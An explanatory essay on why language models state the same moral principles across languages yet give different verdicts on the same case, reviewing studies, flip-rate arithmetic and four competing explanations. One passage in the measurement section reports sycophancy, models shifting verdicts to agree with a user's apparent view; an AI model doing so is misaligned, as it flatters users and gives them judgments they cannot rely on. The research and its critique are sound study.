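# When a language model states the same moral principles in every language but judges cases differently

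## The pattern and how it is observed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text a user supplies. Companies train these models on writing in many languages, and people consult them in many languages, often about moral matters such as a family quarrel or a boss's conduct. When asked general questions about ethics, the models tend to endorse the same broad values, including fairness and the avoidance of harm. But when researchers give the same model one moral case in two languages, its two judgments sometimes conflict.

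Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, describe how a language model judged a story in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the son has dated her for only six months. The model condemned the parents' ultimatum when the story was in English but took their side when it was in Chinese.

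A model could do this even if it agrees, when asked in each language, that we should treat people fairly and avoid harm. That principle does not settle the case, because both sides can appeal to it. A critic of the parents can argue that they single the woman out for her past and leave her without help during a pregnancy. A defender can answer that fairness also covers the people who will pay, and that a mistake about paternity could hurt the whole family for years.

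We are assuming here that the model states the same principle in every language, because Li and colleagues collected its verdicts and reasons but did not ask it general questions about its values. Much of the research likewise measures either principles or verdicts, and few studies measure both in the same model and the same languages.

### How researchers compare verdicts

A verdict is a model's judgment on one concrete case, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". A stated principle is a general moral claim that the model endorses when asked about its values. To compare verdicts across languages, researchers need parallel cases, which are versions of the same case in two or more languages with the morally relevant facts held fixed. Translation usually changes other details. In one story that Li and colleagues used, the English narrator watches YouTube clips about a meat smoker and texts a picture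 of it, while the Chinese narrator watches videos on the app Xiaohongshu and sends a WeChat link. Few readers would judge the narrator differently because of these changes, but someone still has to decide whether they are harmless.

The input language is the language of the case, and the reasoning language is the language in which the model writes its rationale, the reasons it gives before or after its verdict. The two can differ. For example, a researcher can supply an English story and instruct the model to think and answer only in Chinese. This instruction controls the language of the model's written output but does not reveal the computation that produced it.

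The flip rate is the share of cases on which the verdict changes when one condition, such as the language, changes. It captures changes that overall totals can miss. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, condemned 42.7% of the narrators in a set of Reddit dilemmas when story and rationale were both in English, and 44.8% when both were in Chinese. The totals were close because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, but 15.6% of the individual verdicts changed.

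A flip rate also needs a baseline, because models contradict themselves within a single language. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small models three differently framed questions about each of several moral scenarios, always from within one ethical theory. They then translated the answers into formal logic to find contradictions. In the worst combination, 78% of answer pairs conflicted. The framings also shifted the moral emphasis a little, so some of those conflicts may reflect real differences between the questions. Still, a model this inconsistent would produce flips between English and Chinese even if language had no effect on it.

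### The vocabulary of theories and foundations

Researchers describe what a model says about ethics in terms borrowed from philosophy and psychology. The terms from philosophy include three theories. Under consequentialism, whether an act is right depends on its outcomes. In utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Under deontology, an act is right if it respects duties and rules, whatever the outcome. Virtue ethics focuses on the character of the person who acts. Nokhiz and colleagues use lying to illustrate the difference. A strict deontologist refuses to lie even when the truth causes harm, a utilitarian lies if that prevents harm, and a virtue ethicist tells the truth because honesty is part of being a good person.

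Moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that Haidt and Joseph proposed in 2004, sorts moral concerns into five types: care (sensitivity to suffering), fairness (reciprocity, justice and rights), loyalty (commitment to one's group), authority (duty, legitimate leadership and tradition) and purity (sanctity and the avoidance of contamination). A later version has six types because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Li and colleagues use this version, and in their illustration equality is prominent in English and loyalty in Chinese.

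Critics of moral foundations theory discussed in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) reject its claim that the foundations are innate and find its choice of factors contrived. Studies of language models mostly use the foundations as labels for sorting reasons and cases, which doesn't require the foundations to be innate. A harder worry is that five or six labels may not cover everything that matters morally in every language.

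### Four things that people call a model's principles

People who say that a model "has" certain principles may mean any of four things, and each requires a different procedure. The table's right-hand column gives invented examples for the paternity test.

| What counts as the principle | How a researcher obtains it | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| The ethical theory the model names | Ask an open question such as "What is your ethical logic?" | "I weigh outcomes against duties" |
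| Its ratings on a values questionnaire | Have it score or rank values on a fixed scale | Care and fairness at the top, purity at the bottom |
| The considerations it cites | Read the rationale and classify the reasons in it | "The parents are treating her as a suspect" |
| The priorities inferred from its verdicts | Collect many verdicts and fit a statistical model to them | Signs of harm move its verdicts more than signs of disloyalty |

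The last row needs some explanation. Researchers score each case for how prominently each foundation figures in it, then fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for the odds of a yes-or-no outcome:

log [P(condemn) / (1 − P(condemn))] = β₀ + Σ β_d · s_d

Here s_d is the case's score on foundation d. The weight β_d measures how much that foundation moves the model towards or away from condemning, and β₀ is the model's general tendency to condemn. Ranking the foundations by the strength of their weights gives the model's priority order without asking it about its values.

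Stability in one of these four does not guarantee stability in the others. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asked eight models about their ethics and then gave them classic dilemmas. When told to rank the five moral foundations, all eight ranked care and fairness in the top two, and five gave exactly the same order. Their verdicts were less uniform. Seven would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but only one, Gemini, would push a man off a footbridge to save the five. A consistent consequentialist would treat the two cases alike, because in both one person dies instead of five. Despite their near-identical rankings, the models also disagreed about whom to leave behind on an overloaded lifeboat: four chose the artist, three the grandmother and one an able-bodied sailor.

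Questionnaire scores can hold fairly steady when the language changes. *GYROval* (2026) gave eleven models a test of cultural values in English and in Russian. Scores shifted slightly with language, but the models ranked in much the same order (the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.82). A stable ranking doesn't show how any of the models would judge a case. Even without a change of language, questionnaire answers seem only weakly linked to choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' scores on a standard values questionnaire correlated with their choices in scenarios at only about 0.3. The link was also weak for people, at 0.4.

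The reasons models cite depend on whether they reason before or after deciding. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on 640 trolley-style cases in English and sorted the reasons in their rationales into consequentialist and deontological ones. When the models reasoned before deciding, the two kinds were nearly balanced. When they decided first and explained afterwards, consequentialist reasons led by 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet the models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first (0.79 against 0.64 on a scale where 1 means always), even though their rationales cited outcomes less.

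The reasons a model cites may also differ from the ones that best predict its choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A formula fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones about 80% of the time. The attribute the model named was the one the formula identified as decisive only 61% of the time. Naming one of the four attributes at random would match about 25% of the time, so the self-reports carry some information. These were not moral choices, and the priorities behind moral verdicts might be easier or harder to report.

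A model's verdicts can differ between languages even if its priority order stays the same. If the weights in the formula are the same in English and Chinese but β₀ is lower in Chinese, the model will condemn a borderline case in one language and excuse it in the other.

### Where the talk and the verdicts come from

A language model learns to state moral principles and to judge cases from the same sources, in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. That collection includes general moral discussion, such as essays on duty or codes of professional ethics, and moral verdicts, such as forum threads in which strangers tell a poster that he behaved badly. Writers in different languages may discuss different situations or reach different conclusions about the same ones.

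Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked for traces of this in OLMo 2, a model whose training data can be searched. They searched the data for phrases that matched the model's answers to moral questions. About 97% of the web documents matched to English answers were in English, and about 89% of those matched to Chinese answers were in Chinese. This is partly to be expected, since a Chinese phrase will mostly match Chinese text, and a match does not prove that the document shaped the answer. But only about 3% of the text in the English answers overlapped word for word with the matched passages. The model seems to assemble its moral reasoning from many sources, which differ by language.

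Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that models got their values mainly from the example answers, although a common account credits the preferred answers. The study tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on contested topics throughout this training. One Llama model, fine-tuned on logged chatbot conversations, became markedly more neutral on immigration within the first tenth of the run. The same model moved towards supporting immigration when it was fine-tuned on a different set of examples. Preference optimisation usually changed little afterwards, because the better and worse answers in the standard datasets expressed nearly the same values.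 It changed more when the researchers built pairs that differed in values.

Samway and colleagues did find modest shifts when they compared four models before and after preference training. All four chose to save the larger group more often afterwards, while the rationales of the three larger models moved towards duties and rules. In those three, the same training moved the stated reasons and the choices in opposite directions. This can happen because the usual training objectives score each answer on its own and do not compare the principle a model states in one conversation with the verdict it gives in another. If the two agree, it is because they agreed in the training examples or because the model generalised from one to the other.

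### What is in dispute

A model that endorses the same principle in two languages but judges the paternity test differently in each raises three questions. The first is whether a user can rely on its self-reported values, such as "fairness matters most to me", to predict what it will condemn. The second is whether its descriptions of its priorities draw on its own decision process. A correct description might instead be a guess based on training text about how people and chatbots reason, which an outside observer could also make. The third is whether its principles govern its verdicts, so that changing the principle would change the verdict.

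The answers can differ. A model's verdicts might follow a stable set of priorities that it cannot name. Or a model might predict its own verdicts accurately even though the principles it states have no effect on them.

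## Four explanations of the pattern

Suppose a model endorses fairness in both English and Chinese but condemns the parents in English and excuses them in Chinese. It may have learned to talk about fairness without learning to apply it. It may have the same priorities in both languages but require more apparent wrongdoing in Chinese before it condemns someone. It may be responding sensibly to different social expectations. Or the conflict may come mostly from how researchers ask their questions.

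Few of the researchers who defend these explanations were writing about exactly this pattern. Some tested models only in English, and others wrote about medicine or rhyme schemes, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to moral verdicts in two languages.

### The disconnection view

On the disconnection view, a model learns to state principles and to judge cases as separate skills, and the principles have little influence on its verdicts. This sounds odd because people are rarely like that. Someone who can explain clearly why it is unfair to hold a person's past against them will usually notice when parents do this to their son's girlfriend.

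Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this inference works for people and why it may fail for models. People misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. A person who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Formally, an interpretation f of a concept labels each possible use as valid or invalid, f* is the correct interpretation, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A small set of questions S is a good test of human understanding if

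f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f*.

The guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. A model may have an interpretation that no person would have, which matches f* on every exam question but differs from it elsewhere. In the paper's example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme when asked to use it, and then identified its words as not rhyming.

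The argument is harder to apply to ethics. Two words either rhyme or they don't, but reasonable people disagree about whether the paternity test is unfair, so a researcher can't just mark the model's verdict wrong. That is a good reason to look for contradictions instead, as Nokhiz and colleagues do. They argue that a plausible ethical justification is no evidence that a model will stick to the principle behind it. They add that the major ethical theories all require some consistency. Deontologists want rules that apply to everyone alike, consequentialists need a stable ordering of outcomes, and virtue ethicists value integrity. A model that can't keep to its own principles meets none of these standards. They conclude that developers should establish coherence before asking whose values a model shares.

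Other researchers make the same distinction in different terms. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, follow the philosopher Julia Haas and her colleagues in separating moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. A model could imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's values resemble ours from whether it can identify and apply the principles that turn values into decisions, and the two need separate tests.

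*Knowing But Not Doing* calls the mismatch a "knowledge–action gap". It reports that models could identify the action that expresses a given value more reliably than they chose that action when told to play someone who holds the value. But people also fall short of the values they profess, and we don't usually conclude that their values are mere talk. A defender of the disconnection view therefore has to show, beyond the mismatch, that the stated principle makes little difference to the verdict, so that a model with a different principle would judge much the same.

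The view offers a simple explanation of the language pattern. General remarks about fairness may be much the same in any language, while judgments about in-laws and bosses vary more from place to place. Farid and colleagues found that the sources behind a model's answers differ by language, so a model could end up stating the same principles in every language but judging cases differently.

### The severity view

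On the severity view, a model ranks moral considerations in the same order of importance in two languages, but its severity threshold, the amount of apparent wrongdoing required before it condemns, is higher in one of them. Similarly, two teachers can rank a pile of essays in the same order and still fail different numbers of students because one teacher is stricter.

Li and colleagues defend this view for English and Chinese. They call the change "calibration drift", as opposed to "value drift", in which the priorities themselves would change. In the regression formula for verdicts, the general tendency to condemn, β₀, changes while the ranking of the weights β_d stays the same.

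Some invented numbers show how this could flip a verdict. Suppose the weighted moral concerns in the paternity case add up to 1.0 in both languages, and β₀ is −0.6 in English and −1.4 in Chinese. The log-odds of condemning the parents are then 0.4 in English and −0.4 in Chinese, or probabilities of about 60% and 40%. If the parents had done something much worse and the concerns added up to 4.0, the probabilities would be about 97% and 93%, and the model would condemn them in either language. So if the severity view is right, flips should occur mostly in borderline cases.

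The changes in verdict should also mostly go one way. A higher threshold in Chinese can turn "wrong" into "not wrong", but it can't do the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts changed in both directions, so a moving threshold can't fully explain that model's changes. Li and colleagues partly allow for this, because they require only the ranking of the weights to stay stable, not their sizes. For example, a model might weight care at 3 and loyalty at 2 in English, but care at 3 and loyalty at 0.5 in Chinese. Care comes first in both languages, but disloyalty counts for far less in Chinese. This looser version of the view fits more of the data but predicts less about what the model will do.

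Bilingual people also tend to judge more leniently in a foreign language, and Li and colleagues speculate that training text might carry similar associations, which would shift the models' threshold. They also consider that the models may deliberate less in Chinese, because they write much shorter rationales in that language and lenient verdicts tend to come with shorter rationales.

This view is appealing partly because adjusting a threshold should be easier than retraining a model's priorities. But Li and colleagues also conclude that the reasoning language activates "genuinely different moral frameworks", which is hard to reconcile with unchanged priorities. Both claims can be true only if the frameworks are the reasons the model states in its rationale and the priorities are how heavily it weighs each consideration in reaching a verdict. The rationale would then be a poor guide to what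 determined the verdict.

A more basic objection is that the model may have no priority order to preserve. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, point out that a ranking must be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as wrong as B, and B is at least as wrong as C, then A is at least as wrong as C. They imagine a model that chooses among military targets. Striking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking of moral concerns can describe its choices, even if it gives a sensible explanation for each one.

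Averaging can hide such cycles. Suppose that in one batch of questions a model judges A worse than B 90% of the time and B worse than C 90% of the time, but A worse than C only 40% of the time. In another batch the figures are 40%, 40% and 90%. Each batch contains a cycle, but the average for each pair is 65%, which gives a ranking of A, B, C from worst to least bad that the model followed in neither batch. Wasson and colleagues found this kind of artefact in real models. The regression that Li and colleagues use also pools hundreds of cases, so a stable ranking of its weights might partly reflect the pooling.

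### The context view

On the context view, the model may not be making a mistake, because a case told in Chinese implies different social expectations from the same case told in English, and a sensitive judge takes them into account.

In a community where parents routinely support a grown son's household and have a say in how he runs it, their demand for a paternity test might pass as an ordinary precaution. In a community that expects parents to stay out of their children's relationships, the same demand might be a serious insult. Someone who believes in treating the woman fairly could excuse the demand in the first community and condemn it in the second without changing that principle.

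Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), who include the moral philosopher Peter Railton, are among the strongest defenders of adaptation. In *MET*, they argue that models should reason within the user's linguistic and cultural context, because local values shape what counts as a sound judgment. They also object to the literal translations that most researchers use, because a story set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's restaurant is still American when translated into Korean. In their collection of dilemmas, they replace such details with local ones, so Amazon might become the Korean technology company Naver.

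Their method goes further than the example of the precaution and the insult, because the principle changes along with the verdict. The model first chooses theories, values and reasoning strategies that suit the case and the culture from a list of 37, and then reasons from them in the user's language. In their illustration, it reasons from first principles in English, but in Korean it uses contractarianism, which grounds moral rules in agreement. One could accept that a single principle applies differently in different places and still doubt that a model should switch theories when the user switches languages.

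*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares the cultural values that models express in English and in Chinese. It treats moderate differences as normal and raises more concern about models that seem to express one common set of values whatever the user's background.

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dispute in medicine. Many researchers assume that a correct medical answer is correct in every language, and that a model that answers differently in Hindi may endanger patients. Their opponents reply that good medical advice depends partly on where the patient lives. For instance, American and German-speaking doctors have the same evidence about osteoporosis, but their guidelines use different tools to decide who needs treatment. Bui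 and colleagues take neither side. A drug works the same way everywhere, while screening guidelines can reasonably differ. Nobody has yet sorted medical questions into these two kinds, and moral questions may need the same sorting.

The weakest point in the context view is the step from language to culture. As Bui and colleagues note, a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they use language as a stand-in for culture. Guessing culture from language is reasonable when the model knows nothing else about the user, but often it knows more. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) considers a user with a fixed identity who asks the same question in two languages. It counts answers that differ in meaning as a failure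 to follow instructions, because the language has overridden what the user said about herself. A woman who tells the model that she and her family live in Chicago shouldn't get a different verdict on her in-laws because she typed in Spanish. The context view therefore justifies a change of verdict only when the language gives the model relevant information it didn't already have.

### The measurement view

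The measurement view is that much of the pattern comes from the tests. Questions about principles are so vague that a model can endorse the same principles in every language, and its verdicts on cases vary for reasons unrelated to values.

Both sides of the paternity dispute can appeal to fairness, so endorsing it in two languages commits a model to very little. Rankings of values can show preferences that a model doesn't have, although they look more informative. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of making a model choose between two values, such as truthfulness and privacy. A model with no settled preference still has to pick one, and that pick counts as much as a firm conviction. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the remaining preferences matched the models' choices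 in concrete dilemmas much better. When they also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, the match largely disappeared, because many models made too few definite choices to support a ranking. The size of the gap between principles and choices thus depended heavily on which answers were allowed.

Verdicts can also be unreliable. Libert and colleagues describe a software agent that monitors an industrial site, detects a chemical leak and has instructions to wait for legal review before acting. Paraphrasing the scenario shouldn't change what the agent does. If the researchers make the spill steadily worse, from a contained breach to one that poisons a nearby school, the agent may switch from waiting to acting, but it shouldn't switch back. Models often fail such tests in English, and a translation changes every word of a case.

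Models also tend to agree with what the user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* traces this to training that rewards agreement with users. If a translator makes the narrator sound slightly more sure of himself, the model's verdict could change even though the facts of the case stay the same.

The relevant measure is therefore the excess disagreement, which is how much the flip rate between two languages exceeds the baseline within one. If verdicts flip in 16% of cases between English and Chinese but also in 14% of cases between two English paraphrases, language may account for very little. The paraphrases should differ from each other about as much as a translation differs from its original. If they differ less, the comparison will exaggerate the role of language.

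The inconsistency could be a fault in the test or in the model. Libert and colleagues blame the model and conclude that current models lack the coherent policy that any attempt at alignment presupposes. That conclusion supports the disconnection view at least as much as the measurement view. One way to decide is to improve the test and see whether the problem goes away. RIET Lab, which wrote the position paper that separates having values from applying principles, tried this with its own benchmark. It now attributes a large share of the models' low scores to the output format and the framing of the task rather than to an inability to reason.

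### Which views can be true together

Most of these views are compatible in their moderate forms. The severity view concerns the priorities behind a model's verdicts and the disconnection view concerns its stated principles, so both can be true of the same model. The severity and context views can also both be true. If Chinese speakers are more forgiving of interfering parents, a sensitive judge may adopt a higher threshold in Chinese. Some of the flips in any study will be noise, whatever explains the others.

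The explanations conflict in their stronger versions. If nearly all the disagreement between languages is noise, the other views have almost nothing to explain. If stated principles have no influence on verdicts, a model can't be applying one principle to two social settings, although its verdicts might still happen to suit both. And if a model rightly puts loyalty first in one language and equality first in another, its priorities have changed, which the severity view rules out. Different views may also hold for different models, or for different cases within one model.

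Unlike the other explanations, the context view includes a claim about what a model ought to do. Evidence that a model picks up social expectations from the language would not settle whether it should act on them. Li and colleagues add that, even if the variation is legitimate, users get different verdicts without knowing it.

Five tests can help tell the views apart. Researchers can reword a case within one language, compare the priority order across languages, or put a different principle in the prompt. They can also ask the model to predict its verdict on a case and then present that case in a separate conversation, or compare its verdicts with those of people who speak each language. The table gives the result to expect under each view. Some entries are imprecise because the views' defenders have not committed to a prediction for every test.

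| Test | Disconnection view | Severity view | Context view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording within one language | Verdicts may change often, since no principle holds them steady | Few changes, mostly in borderline cases | Few changes unless the new wording alters the social setting | About as many changes as between languages |
| Stability of the priority order | No clear prediction, but the order need not match the stated principles | Same order in every language | Order may change where local expectations differ | Order varies with the format of the questions, even within one language |
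| Changing the principle in the prompt | Little effect on verdicts | Verdicts may change, but one language stays harsher | Verdicts follow the new principle, applied to the local setting | Effect depends on wording, and precise principles work better than vague ones |
| The model's forecast of its own verdicts | Poor when the model relies on its stated principles | Right about which cases are worse, but may miss the change in harshness | Good if the model knows the language and setting in advance | Better with specific questions and verdicts averaged over several wordings |
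| Fit with local human norms | No particular fit | Fit only where local people are harsher or more lenient in the same way | Verdicts in each language move towards those of the relevant community | No consistent fit once researchers allow for noise |

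## Whether verdicts change with language while the cited reasons stay the same

### Early signs of the pattern

An early study, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), collected verdicts and reasons from the same models on the same cases. The researchers gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 a multilingual version of the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest introduced in 1979. The test presents dilemmas, each with twelve considerations that might bear on it. In one dilemma that the researchers added, a software engineer called Timmy has promised to officiate at his best friend's wedding but discovers a bug that only he can fix and that puts many customers' privacy at risk. The model decides what Timmy should do, then ranks the four considerations that matter most. These receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 points,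 in order, and the reasoning score counts only the points for considerations that appeal to broad principles, such as justice and individual rights, rather than to self-interest or established norms.

Reasoning scores were high in both English and Russian, yet GPT-4's and Llama 2's verdicts differed more between these two languages than between any other pair. ChatGPT's verdicts, however, were similar in English and Russian.

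Similar scores don't show that a model's reasons were similar. The customers' right to privacy and the duty to follow one's conscience could both count as principled considerations, but privacy favours fixing the bug, while conscience might favour going to the wedding.

Other early studies used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, put 6,500 such scenarios to five models in ten languages and found that preferences varied between languages within the same model. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models in 107 languages and measured six preferences, such as how often a model spared humans over pets or the young over the old. Llama 3.1 70B always favoured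 humans over animals in most languages, but it gave animals more weight in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. These studies compared the models' choices but not their reasons.

### Thirteen models in six languages

Farid and colleagues compared both on a much larger scale. The 2026 revision of their paper covers 13 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, tested in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models were told to reason step by step in the language of the case before giving a verdict. The cases came from four collections, and the researchers used weighted F1 to score how well the verdicts matched human ones. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is close to the share of correct answers when the two possible answers are equally common.

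| Collection | Cases | Whose verdicts count as correct | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralExceptQA | 148 cases of rule-breaking from psychology studies | People judging in English | English highest, at 0.72 |
| ETHICS | Five sets, on common sense, duty, justice, well-being and virtue | People judging in English | English highest in every set, from 0.77 to 0.93 |
| CMoralEval | 6,072 items originally written in Chinese | Chinese annotators | Russian highest, at 0.51 |
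| UniMoral | 194 dilemmas with two possible actions each | Speakers of each of the six languages | English 0.75, Spanish 0.63, Chinese 0.62, Russian 0.57, Arabic 0.47, Hindi 0.32 |

The CMoralEval result is weak evidence about which language is best. Each item pairs a situation with either the right or the wrong action, so guessing would score about 0.5.

A separate analysis measured how often a model's verdict on the same case changed between languages, regardless of the human verdicts. For cases from English sources, the verdict changed 18% of the time between English and Spanish, 20% between English and Russian, and 21% between English and Chinese. For the Chinese cases, it changed 18% of the time between Chinese and English. The rates were lower on UniMoral, at 9% to 13% among English, Spanish and Russian.

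The reasons seemed to vary less. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B score how strongly each of Qwen3.5-27B's rationales reflected ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism had the largest share in every language except Hindi, with 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology led with 38%. The rationales also followed similar steps in all six languages, commonly identifying the problem and applying an ethical theory, and hardly ever suggesting consulting someone else.

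Farid and colleagues conclude that a change of language alters a model's verdicts much more than it alters the moral ideas the model uses to explain them. This would fit the disconnection view well, because the model would be giving the same kind of explanation for different decisions. But the conclusion holds only if language causes the changes in verdict and the reasons really stay the same.

### How much disagreement comes from language

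To work out how much of a flip rate is excess disagreement, suppose a model condemns the parents in the paternity case with probability p in English and q in Chinese. If a researcher asks once in each language, the chance that the two verdicts differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

If the researcher asks twice in English, the chance of different verdicts is 2p(1 − p). For two questions in Chinese it is 2q(1 − q). The average of these is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this average from the disagreement between languages leaves the excess:

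(p + q − 2pq) − (p + q − p² − q²) = (p − q)².

Suppose a model choosing between two verdicts gives the first one 90% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Chinese. An English answer and a Chinese answer will then differ 42% of the time. Two English answers will differ 18% of the time and two Chinese answers 48%, for an average of 33%. The excess of 9 percentage points is the square of the difference between the two rates (0.3² = 0.09). The model's ordinary inconsistency therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the disagreement between the languages.

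Over many cases, the excess is the average of (p − q)², so it is zero only if language leaves every probability unchanged. It doesn't count how often the model's usual verdict reverses. If the probability of condemning falls from 55% to 45%, the usual verdict reverses, but (p − q)² is only 0.01. If it falls from 100% to 60%, (p − q)² is 0.16, although the model still usually condemns.

The calculation may still be needed when the researcher sets the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text, and at zero it always takes the likeliest one, so the same prompt should produce the same verdict every time. But agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that language caused every flip.

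A translation also changes the wording, and rewording the case in English might have changed the verdict too. The baseline should therefore come from several equally good wordings of the case in each language. The same formula applies if p is now the share of English wordings that lead the model to condemn and q is the share of Chinese wordings that do. A model that condemned under nine out of ten wordings in each language would give opposite verdicts in 18% of comparisons between one English text and one Chinese text, even though language made no difference.

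This assumes that the wordings are independent. A close translation keeps some features of the original, such as the order of the facts, so the verdicts on the two may match more often than verdicts on two independent wordings would. The estimated excess would then be too low, possibly negative.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of rewording at temperature zero. They wrote five paraphrases of the sentence that introduces the brake failure and tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. On average, any two paraphrases led to different choices 19% of the time. Farid and colleagues found about the same rate of disagreement when they compared English with Spanish, Russian or Chinese.

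One can't subtract one figure from the other, because the models and cases differ and some of the 14 languages, such as Zulu and Uyghur, are probably harder for the models. But a flip rate of around 20% could arise without any effect of language. Farid and colleagues report no rewording baseline for their own cases, so we don't know how far their flip rate exceeds what rewording alone would produce.

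### Whether the translations are to blame

An excess would show a systematic difference between the two versions of a case, but a bad translation could still be the cause. Farid and colleagues machine-translated three of their four collections with SeamlessM4T-v2. To rule translation out, they rely on the fourth, UniMoral, whose cases and human verdicts they describe as native to each language. English still had the highest score there and verdicts still differed, so they conclude that translation can't be the main explanation.

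But the UniMoral cases are translations too. For *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) used a language model to develop 16 classic dilemmas into 144 new cases in English, and added 200 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. They then translated everything into the other five languages with SeamlessM4T-v2, the same system that Farid and colleagues used. After a manual check, they asked three people per language to judge each case, so the human verdicts themselves are not translated.

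The models read the original text in English and translations in every other language, so translation could explain the higher English score on UniMoral. This possibility weakens the argument considerably.

Some of the translations are poor. In an example that Kumar and Jurgens print, a police officer called Kevin has orders to arrest his cousin on circumstantial evidence. In English, he can make the arrest or investigate further, at the risk that the real culprit will strike again. The Chinese version of the second option leaves out the action, so all that remains is a sentence fragment about more victims and lost trust in the police. The Chinese annotators had the same problem, so a bad translation can distort both the model's answer and the human verdict used as the standard.

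Farid and colleagues also checked whether the translations preserved meaning. They used a program that assigns similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings, and found that versions of the same case clustered together. This shows that the versions are about the same situation, but they could still contain small errors that matter morally, such as a missing action or a change in who is at fault.

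Li and colleagues have a better argument that poor translation did not cause most of the changes between English and Chinese. By a similar measure, their translations of cases originally in Chinese were closer to the source than their translations of cases originally in English, yet language had a larger effect on the Chinese cases. If poor translation caused most of the changes, we would expect a larger effect on the English cases.

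### Different values or weaker language skills

Models might score low on UniMoral in Arabic and Hindi because they judge by values that speakers of those languages don't share, or because they have trouble with the languages or the task. The scores of individual models mostly support the second explanation, at least for Hindi.

If both actions are correct about equally often, a model that guesses should score around 0.5, and one that always picks the same action should score about 0.33. In Hindi, 11 of the 13 models scored below 0.33 or only just above it, and two of them scored 0.13. To score that low, a model has to usually choose the action that people rejected, or fail to give usable answers. A difference in values is unlikely to produce such scores across a varied set of dilemmas, but a model could easily get them by confusing the answer codes or not answering in the required format.

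The same models sometimes did very well in Hindi on other cases. Gemma 4 26B scored 0.13 on UniMoral but 0.93 on the common-sense set of ETHICS. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 on the justice set and 0.13 on the duty set. These models can evidently read Hindi, so the failures are probably related to the particular prompts. Each collection had its own prompt in each language, and some prompts allowed the answer "uncertain", which matches neither human verdict.

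Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on UniMoral in Hindi (0.79) than in English (0.77), and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.70 in Hindi and 0.72 in English. If the low average came from Hindi speakers' distinctive values, these two models should have done poorly in Hindi too.

In the earlier study by Khandelwal and colleagues, ChatGPT's reasoning score was about 48 in English but about 26 in Hindi, which is no better than choosing considerations at random. GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT in Hindi, and its verdicts varied much less between languages.

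Jin and colleagues found that, for most of their models, the match with human choices was no worse in languages with fewer speakers. This seems to be evidence on the other side, but a good match on their measure doesn't show that a model understood the question. The measure compares average preferences, and many human preferences in the Moral Machine are moderate. A model that partly guessed would also appear to have moderate preferences. GPT-4o Mini did worst largely because its preferences were too extreme; for example, it always saved humans over pets.

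The UniMoral scores also depend on the people who supplied the verdicts. Models changed at most 13% of their answers between English and Russian, but their average score was 18 points lower in Russian. If the human verdicts had been the same in both languages, changing 13% of the answers could have lowered accuracy by only about 13 points. The score isn't exactly accuracy, but the gap suggests that the Russian and English annotators chose differently in some cases, or that the models gave more unusable answers in Russian.

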